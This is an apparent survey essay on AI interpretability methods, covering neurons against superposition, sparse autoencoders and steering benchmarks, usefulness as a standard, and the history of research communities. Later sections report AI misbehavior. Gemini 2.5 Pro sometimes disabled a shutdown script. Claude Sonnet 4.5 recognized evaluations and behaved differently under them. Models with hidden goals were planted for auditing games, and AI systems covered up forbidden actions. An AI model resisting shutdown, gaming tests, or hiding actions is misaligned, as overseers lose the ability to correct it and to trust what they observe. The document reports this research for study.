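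Sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for the number of places tested. Researchers therefore need to compare the readable features they find in a trained network with those from a random one.

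As with single units, knowing what activates a feature is not enough to know what it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to "green" when a model reads a question about the color of grass. They come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and similar examples activate them most strongly. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for numerical color codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

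The researchers then gave the model Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 using the features' top examples. With information about the later features that these features connect to, it improved to 0.381. Ten groups is a small sample, but the first score is close to guessing, so lists of top examples are a weak basis for claims about what a feature does.

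### Cammarata's case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued that the field had turned away from neurons by mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* says that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition in InceptionV1. In one example, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and later layers were thought to recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both share.

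Cammarata attributes the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to its architecture and to weak tools. Retraining the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, made 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space caused superposition, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is the most direct evidence against superposition in Cammarata's essay, though it concerns one family of image networks.

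For language models, Cammarata gives a rough estimate from "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, treating the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate poles. About 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A neuron that responds to one thing with positive values and to something unrelated with negative values could therefore count as two poles with one job each.

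The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who didn't know this history might count two jobs rather than one that grew. Cammarata says the figure also changes with the threshold for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata asks readers to treat the figure as a rough indication and presents the essay as a "working hypothesis".

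*Media Monitor* reports several replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's, because labeling every neuron would still not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

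### New measurements in language models

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provided more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the parts of the model that caused them and the parts that used them. Most neurons had a single function or one that was far more important than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

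They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, so a vague description might be enough. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

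In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether this sparsity holds in other models. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A larger model can therefore need a smaller share of its neurons and still require a much longer explanation for each prediction. The group also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is always on. If that expert is counted, the original procedure keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. The group plans to test the 90 percent estimate separately.

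What a neuron adds to the model can also be easier to interpret than what activates it. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the author of a Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be distributed across neurons that are individually interpretable.

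The right unit may also differ between parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not among MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This prediction comes from small models and theory, but it could explain how the same model can have readable neurons in its MLPs and distributed features elsewhere.

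### Deciding for a given network

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. Suppose someone claims that five neurons carry the grammatical number of "keys" in a model. If ablating those five doesn't affect verb agreement, other neurons probably carry the number too. If changing them switches the verb from "are" to "is" but also alters predictions about living things, as in the two-neuron example at the start, a direction is the better unit.

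To test for superposition, researchers also have to show that later layers use the proposed combination of neurons. Changing the activations along the "cooking" direction should affect whatever uses that feature and barely affect whatever uses "law" or "baseball". If no later layer uses a pattern spread over many neurons, the pattern may be a by-product, as Cammarata believes the car pattern was.

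In a fair test of the 90 percent estimate, researchers would set the threshold for weak activations in advance, and raters would judge neurons without knowing where the examples came from. Some of the "neurons" would be fakes that combine the texts that most strongly activate two real ones, and others would be random directions or neurons from an untrained network. If raters often found one main function in the fakes, the estimate would reflect people's ability to find connections more than the workings of the model.

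## Practical usefulness as a test of explanations

Raters can see a single function in a neuron that has none, and researchers can likewise convince themselves that they have found a circuit or an algorithm. Some therefore propose judging explanations from linguists, causal modelers and neuroscientists alike by a practical test, which is whether the explanation lets someone do something better than they could without it. For example, a researcher who claims to know where a model stores the grammatical number of "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet" should be able to use that knowledge to correct the model's agreement errors. This should work better than the baseline of simply training the model on more sentences with attractors, which requires no knowledge of its internals.

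In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) give the best argument for testing explanations by their usefulness, which is that researchers easily fool themselves. Their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how accurate the reconstruction had to be, or what greater accuracy would let anyone do. The team now thinks it would have learned faster from "proxy tasks". These have a clear result, and researchers can attempt them on today's models. They stand in for a goal that researchers cannot test yet, such as catching a future model that deceives its developers.

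Researchers cannot easily fool themselves about whether an explanation helps with a practical task, because the result does not depend on how convincing the explanation sounds. But they can still choose the wrong task. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but fail to detect a model that deceives strategically.

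### Steering against prompting

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a language model bring up a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it follows an unrelated instruction. Their coauthors include Geiger and Potts, who helped develop causal abstraction. They used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of two layers in each model, they sampled 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. They had a language model write passages containing each concept to train the methods that learn from labeled examples.

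Another language model then rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A method that makes the model talk only about the bridge therefore fails.

The benchmark also tests detection, which is telling passages with the concept from passages without it. Some passages without the concept use related words in a different sense. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over both models, and a dash means the method was not part of that test.

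| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra parameters. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept and uses it for both detection and steering. It came close to prompting on the smaller model but fell far behind on the larger one, where prompting scored about 1.07.

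The linear probe is among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering, another case where information is easy to decode from a direction that gives little control. Choosing autoencoder features with labeled examples made them much better for detection and slightly worse for steering. However, a high detection score means less here than it seems to, since counting words scored 0.914 because the vocabulary of the machine-written passages reveals the concept.

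A feature could represent the Golden Gate Bridge and still be less effective at steering a model than a prompt asking for the bridge, so the steering scores do not show that the features fail to represent the concepts. Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions, and because a steering vector interferes with whatever else the activations encode. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models follow instructions less well, whichever method they used.

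The features may also have had the wrong labels. They were labelled automatically, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels tend to name single words and miss abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post, found the tag that this frequency predicted best, and kept only the 50 strongest matches. On several forums, steering the 9-billion-parameter model with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. Most of the gap with prompting closed when they considered only whether the concept appeared in the answer.

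The two results are not directly comparable because Wu and colleagues sampled concepts at random, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose the most promising features, partly by estimating how well they steer. The chosen features also beat random ones when both kept their old labels, so some of the gain came from choosing better features. The result shows that some features cause what their labels describe, but not that a dictionary contains a good feature for any concept a user might want.

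Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and doubt its value in products, but they consider it useful in research for testing labels. If researchers label a feature "baseball" because of the texts that activate it, the match may be a coincidence of those texts. Coincidence is much less likely if turning the feature up also makes the model write about baseball.

### Known targets and unexpected findings

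The DeepMind team had expected sparse autoencoders to help with classification because a probe that uses only a few readable features should be less likely to rely on quirks of its training data, and so should work better on new kinds of data. Nanda and colleagues report that this prediction was mostly false, and that results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. They mention one study in which autoencoder features seemed better than the alternative for detecting personal information, but the features did worse than the alternative on English-only data.

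Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabeled data, where readable features ought to have an advantage. The features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the usual methods brought no consistent improvement.

Sparse autoencoders and related methods did better when researchers did not know in advance what they would find. Nanda and colleagues credit them with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that models plan ahead without stating the plan in their output. They conclude that the technique is good for discovery, but that researchers with a specific question should build a dataset for it instead. AxBench specifies the concept in advance, so it tests autoencoders where they are least useful.

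An auditing game is a better test of discovery. One team trains a hidden goal into a model, and another team, which does not know the goal, tries to find it. Nanda and colleagues regard this as a practical task that itself consists of understanding the model. But they point out that in the best-known example, the auditors had a dataset that included some of the documents used to instill the goal, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search.

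Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report results that avoid this weakness. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer V, turns an activation vector h into a description in ordinary English. The other, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Reinforcement learning trains both copies so that

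R(V(h)) ≈ h

The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with English text in place of a list of feature strengths. Training does not reward the text for being readable or true. Even so, the descriptions of three Claude models became more informative as training progressed. They revealed, for example, a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

On an auditing benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines, and they could succeed without access to the model's training data. Anthropic also used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some of the descriptions it produced indicated that the model believed it was being tested, even though the model had not said so.

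These results are good evidence that the descriptions contain information an auditor can use, but weaker evidence that any single sentence in a description is true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace a statement back to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the verbalizer might invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. Accurate reconstruction does not rule this out, because the reconstructor could ignore a false sentence and recover the vector from the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods, and an auditor who accuses a model of something specific has to rely mostly on such checks.

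### Usefulness as evidence of truth

Arguments for practical tests often conflate three claims: that usefulness is evidence that an explanation is true, that it should determine which research gets time and money, and that it is the goal of the research. Someone can accept any of these and reject the others.

The claim about truth appears in Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, who hold that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behavior and not an artifact of the analysis. How strong this evidence is depends on how often a false explanation would have succeeded too:

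odds after success = odds before × P(success | true) / P(success | false)

Suppose an explanation is as likely to be true as false, and a true one would lead to success 80 percent of the time. If the task is to make a model's tone slightly more positive, many directions might work, so a false explanation could succeed 60 percent of the time. Success then raises the probability that the explanation is true from 50 to only 57 percent. If the task is to name a hidden goal that few people would guess, a false explanation might succeed 2 percent of the time, and success raises the probability to 98 percent.

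Model editing can succeed without confirming the account of fact storage that inspired it. Orgad and colleagues count editing methods that treat MLPs as lookup tables among the best-validated applications of interpretability. Yet Hase and colleagues found that knowing where causal tracing locates a fact hardly helps predict where an edit will work.

Nanda and colleagues' favorite example of useful interpretability leaves a similar doubt. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers subtracted a vector associated with test awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The obvious explanation is that subtracting the vector revealed the model's normal behavior, but it is also possible that the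 vector contained concepts related to misalignment and that subtracting it caused the misbehavior. Nanda and colleagues doubt the second explanation but consider it important to check. One way to do so would be to subtract the vector when the model does not think it is being tested and see whether misbehavior still increases.

A true explanation may have no use when researchers find it. The description of how a small transformer adds numbers on a clock face is among the most complete in the field, but nobody needs a transformer for such sums. Other findings become useful later, so a practical test at the time of discovery would miss their value. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They explained how transformers learn from examples in a prompt. According to Orgad and colleagues, this understanding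 later influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that processes text as a changing internal state.

### Usefulness as a reason to fund research

The DeepMind team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Nanda and colleagues argue that the technique is not useful enough to justify how much the field had invested in it, though they do not call it useless. They advise researchers to limit open exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then show that the findings help with some task, even one as modest as predicting the effect of an intervention.

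Orgad and colleagues want reviewers to apply a related criterion, which they call actionability. By their definition, interpretability work is actionable if its findings guide decisions toward some goal outside interpretability, and people would not have made those decisions otherwise. They rate work on two scales:

- **Concreteness** is how precisely the researchers say what to do. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" scores low, and a specification that someone could implement scores high.
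- **Validation** is how well they have shown that doing it helps.

Wang and colleagues' circuit for identifying indirect objects rates low on both concreteness and testing, though Orgad and colleagues value it as groundwork. Many proposals for checking scientific models are concrete but untested. A project that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters rates high on both scales.

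They have some evidence that such work is uncommon. They cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and, in most cases, do not credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of submissions had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable. However, citations probably understate practical influence, because a method that came out of interpretability may no longer be counted as part of the field. LoReFT, which came second to prompting in the AxBench benchmark, grew out of interpretability findings but is classed there as fine-tuning.

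Orgad and colleagues answer three objections. David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They agree that exploratory work should continue, and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. Others say that safety is the only practical goal that matters, and some of them worry that better understanding will also make AI more capable. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader aim that includes performance and the needs of users. Skeptics doubt that interpretability can compete with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence, and recommend comparing every method with prompting and fine-tuning. This last answer is the most important, because without such comparisons a funder cannot tell whether an explanation is useful enough to justify its cost.

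A commenter on the DeepMind article raises a stronger objection, that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues reply that this might be true, and that part of the field should keep doing basic science. They believe curiosity already draws too many interpretability researchers to such work, so the next researcher should choose practical work. But they admit it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The dispute is partly about how many researchers do each kind of work, and neither side gives figures.

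Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, warns against dismissing whole fields, because experts once regarded neural networks and automatic text generation as dead ends. These examples are a reason for caution, but they include only neglected fields that later succeeded, not those that never did. Potts also rejects the claim that interpretability has not improved AI. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to build one that was among the best of its time.

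Potts thinks safety is the area where the skeptics are closest to being right. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. As far as the public knows, they did not use any analysis of the model's circuits or activations. Potts argues that someone whose livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks should rely on large-scale adversarial testing of behavior for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 soon afterward came closer to the success story Potts was looking for, because work on the model's activations helped repair a behavioral test that had failed.

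### Usefulness as the goal

The DeepMind team aims to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work, go well. Nanda and colleagues care little whether their work still counts as mechanistic interpretability, and they say it often does not. They describe the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as using the model's internals to control it, not as trying to understand those internals. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

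Sometimes the team studies a model's behavior without looking inside it. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through math problems after being told that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The explanation was good by the practical standard because it led directly to a fix. But it didn't explain how the model weighs one instruction against another, which researchers in the other traditions would want to know.

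*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that understanding and usefulness cannot be judged by the same measure. Studying a model's internals takes work that writing prompts does not, so if the two compete on the same tasks, only the methods that perform best will survive, whether or not they produce understanding. This danger is real if usefulness is the only goal, but it is smaller when only someone who has found the right explanation can do the task.

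Anthropic's interpretability team now works on several tasks that come close to this. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term program of breaking networks into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. It now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why.

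Whether an explanation has to be true to be useful depends on what it is used for. A monitor that reliably raises an alarm before a model misbehaves is useful even if the accompanying description of the model's thoughts is wrong. According to Lindsey, investigations of misbehavior often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, so an explanation used there has to be true. An investigator who wrongly concludes that a model was confused, when it knew that its target was real, will probably recommend a fix that does not work.

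## How the standards shaped what labs studied and how they criticized each other

After Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted usefulness as its standard, it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority and took up other questions. The older standards steered research in the same way. Researchers working on GPT-2, for example, asked different questions about the model, and each group could finish its study without answering the others' questions. Psycholinguists tested whether the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. Vig and colleagues measured how much of its gender bias passes through particular attention heads. Wang and colleagues devoted a whole study to how the model chooses a name at the end of one type of sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues asked how well its activations predict the brain activity of people who are reading.

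### From standards to research programs

The titles of well-known papers state different aims. Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues asked in theirs what translation networks "learn about morphology". Tal Linzen and colleagues assessed the "ability" of recurrent networks to learn grammar. The causal abstraction group that Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts built at Stanford looked for "alignments" between the variables of an algorithm and a network's representations. Yamins and colleagues, working in James DiCarlo's lab at MIT, reported in their study of monkey vision that networks built for recognition "predict neural responses". Evelina Fedorenko, also at MIT, coauthored the 2021 comparison of 43 language models with brain recordings, which applied the same standard to language.

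Each standard limits the questions a lab can ask because it requires certain materials. Linguists using probes studied only categories that people had already labeled, and causal modelers studied only tasks with a known algorithm. Neuroscientists need recordings, but researchers can score any number of models on the same recordings. The MIT groups therefore compared dozens of models and asked which designs and training tasks raised the score.

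When researchers changed their standard, their questions changed too. Belinkov and Yoav Goldberg both moved from asking what a probe can find in a network to asking what the network uses. In 2016, they worked on Adi and colleagues' probes of sentence vectors. By 2020, Goldberg had helped to develop amnesic probing, and Belinkov had coauthored the mediation analysis of gender bias and the study of properties that a task does not need.

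The table describes the three traditions and the program that grew out of *Zoom In*.

| Tradition | Typical question | Preferred model and task | Evidence accepted | Finished when | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics (Belinkov, Goldberg, Linzen) | What has the network learned about language, and where is it? | Recurrent networks and BERT; parts of speech, syntax trees, agreement | Probes that beat baselines and control tasks; correct choices on minimal pairs | The property is decodable, or the model passes on sentences that rule out shortcuts | Information the network ignores; computations that match no linguistic category |
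| Causal inference (Geiger, Potts) | Which algorithm does the network follow? | A model that does well on logic, arithmetic or another task with a known algorithm | Interchange interventions with the predicted effects | The algorithm predicts the swaps, ideally on new kinds of input | Abilities for which nobody can write down an algorithm |
| Neuroscience (DiCarlo, Fedorenko) | Which model best accounts for recorded activity? | Many image or language models, compared on the same recordings | Accurate predictions for new stimuli; similar geometry | The score reaches the noise ceiling | Computations that explain little of the variance |
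| Circuit analysis (Olah, Wang) | Which parts produce this behavior, and how? | One network and one narrow behavior, such as detecting curves or choosing a name | Ablation, patching and reading the weights | A readable circuit reproduces the behavior | Backup mechanisms; inputs outside the test set |

Few groups fit entirely in one row. The structural probe also came from Stanford, for example, and neuroscientists such as Sussillo and Barak looked for mechanisms in recurrent networks long before anyone traced a circuit in GPT-2.

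### Four senses of "mechanistic"

The word "mechanistic" has made these differences harder to see. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrow technical sense, it means research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model that explain how it gets from input to output. In the broad technical sense, it covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense refers to whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, and the broad cultural sense takes in all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models. Applied to work from earlier sections, the four senses give different answers:

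| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' name-choosing circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tenney and colleagues' probes of BERT | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimal-pair tests of grammar | No | No | No | Yes |

If "mechanistic interpretability" is used in its narrow cultural sense, two groups could run the same experiment and only one would be doing mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by how the lead authors entered the field. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, suspected in a 2024 post that the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network".

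Some researchers want a stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must trace the complete causal path from input to output. Researchers can still disagree about when such an explanation is complete. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, lists induction heads as an end-to-end circuit, while Saphra and Wiegreffe say they are only one component of such a path. When a model continues "ABABA" with "B", induction heads explain how it finds the earlier "B". A complete account would also explain how the model recognizes a repeating two-token pattern and how it turns the "B" it found into a prediction.

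### How two communities formed

Language researchers were already doing much of what came to be called mechanistic interpretability when Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Belinkov called the algorithms inside a network "mechanisms". In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at the main ACL conference.

Olah, however, worked on images and was arguing against a different group. Machine learning was then mostly about vision. Saphra counted more than three times as many papers at a leading 2020 machine learning conference that referred to the main computer vision conference as papers that referred to any ACL conference. The dominant way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Many researchers had come to distrust these maps, and some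 skeptics dismissed all interpretability because of them. Olah has said that the new term was meant to show these skeptics that circuits were different from saliency maps.

This approach was new among vision researchers. In 2021, former members of Olah's project who had moved to Anthropic turned to language models, where others were already studying neurons, attention heads and the geometry of representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the newcomers' methods as a direct continuation of that work. But they say the discovery of induction heads went further, because it explained how pairs of heads work together, while earlier studies had described heads one at a time.

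Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning, because they believed that AI might threaten human survival and that understanding models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all, since better understanding might also help people build more dangerous systems. Language researchers who did not read the forums often had no idea that this community existed, and the newcomers could easily mistake their absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

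### Complaints about ignored and reinvented work

The two groups came into contact in 2023, when papers from the mechanistic community began to appear at academic conferences. Belinkov complained on social media that a paper on controlling models through their representations "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines. Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel, a coauthor of the amnesic probing study, wrote that many claims in another post had appeared before, and that such omissions were "not atypical".

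These are a handful of posts, and nobody has counted how often papers from either side cite the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe also write as members of the older community, though they discussed their paper with Olah and Nanda, and their examples can be checked. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability start their reading lists on language models with papers from 2021 or 2022, after most of the early probing studies. In his glossary, Nanda credited activation patching to the 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues on editing facts, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used the technique on neural networks in 2020. He treated patching as a core mechanistic technique but listed ROME, the editing method from the same 2022 paper, under "Non-MI Techniques" with probing.

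Unlike crediting the wrong paper, missing an old control can harm a patching experiment, because the control may be what reveals that a result is spurious. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that researchers in 2024 called for using interventions to check the features of sparse autoencoders, echoing a step that Giulianelli and colleagues had taken with probes in 2018.

### Research taste

On the other side, Nanda writes in a glossary that mechanistic interpretability, more often than other work on model internals, studies "concrete models on concrete tasks" in great detail until researchers fully understand them. Nanda adds that the field mostly "feels distinct" in its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence people care about, and advises readers to treat the comparison with some caution.

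The communities' tastes differ partly because their standards differ. Tenney and colleagues surveyed several linguistic tasks across all of BERT's layers and learned at which layers information becomes available. Wang and colleagues took one type of sentence and tried to account for every attention head that mattered. Researchers who want a complete account of one behavior will find the first study shallow, and those interested in language will find the second too narrow. But the communities do not divide along these lines. Lakretz and colleagues, who were studying grammar, had traced agreement to individual units of a recurrent network in 2019, with the same attention to detail as Wang and colleagues. The boundaries drawn in the glossary have also shifted since. Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, described becoming "a big convert to probes" on the 80,000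 Hours podcast and called them simple and boring but effective.

### Venues and funding

Belinkov publicly invited the newcomers to submit their work to ACL conferences and to BlackboxNLP, arguing that shared conferences would help the field even if people disagreed about methods. The 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop received 66 submissions (Belinkov, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and included a panel on mechanistic interpretability with researchers from that community. Nanda conceded there that the mechanistic community had tried to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at the specialized language venues.

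One obstacle was the ACL's preprint policy, which made it harder for authors to post and publicize papers before review. The big machine learning conferences allowed both. Michael Saxon, another language researcher, complained that the policy drove away people early in their careers, who then never engaged with the ACL literature. The ACL dropped the restriction in 2024. The policy cannot have been the only obstacle, because many of the newcomers had no ties to linguistics and preferred to start their own workshops. In a talk on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that members of the mechanistic community still rarely came to ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite the outreach.

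The newer community attracted money and attention. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations, have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked students who had not yet started a doctorate what excited them most, and "overwhelmingly" heard mechanistic interpretability. This gave language researchers good reasons to adopt the label whatever they thought of the methods, so the label's spread is weak evidence that they also adopted a new standard of explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe thank the newer community for making the whole field popular, but warn that some of the money could disappear if people worried about AI risk lose faith in interpretability.

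Disputes about credit and participation differ from disputes about standards in what would settle them. A corrected citation settles who first used patching, and a new submission policy or grant program can change who attends a workshop. Neither would settle whether a probe explains anything without an intervention, or how much of a behavior a circuit has to cover. Researchers also disagree about standards within each community. Jain and Wallace argued with Wiegreffe and Pinter about attention within language research, and Makelov and colleagues argued with Wu and colleagues about dormant pathways within causal and mechanistic work.

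### Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history hardly mentions neuroscience groups, whose exchanges with interpretability researchers have been mostly about standards. Some neuroscientists, such as Lillicrap and Kording, doubted even the goal of finding a short description of a network. The best answer to that doubt so far is the readable algorithm found in the clock-arithmetic network, though it is little evidence about a network trained on most of the internet.

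Others object to how interpretability researchers draw conclusions. Hu and colleagues and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* do so with examples from neuroscience's past. Lampinen and colleagues instead used artificial networks to expose weaknesses in regression and RSA, two of neuroscientists' main tools.

The most direct exchange was a commentary in which Dehaene and Naccache raised objections to Anthropic's global workspace results and proposed new tests. A test can settle a disagreement better than an analogy can, because both sides can say in advance which result would count against their view.

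Neuroscientists have also become interested in using interpretability methods in their own work. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, written by a neuroscientist, argues that these methods have "underappreciated potential" for extracting scientific facts from trained models, especially facts about biological brains. On this view, researchers would begin an explanation with a network that predicts neural responses, then examine its internals to find out why it predicts them.

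### Shared tasks and workshops in 2025 and 2026

Researchers from different communities now submit methods to the same test, which is the clearest sign that these communities are mixing. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for which a workshop founded by language researchers adopted MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. MIB scores methods by the effects of interventions, so it can rank different ways of meeting the causal standard but cannot compare that standard with others, such as how closely a network matches a brain.

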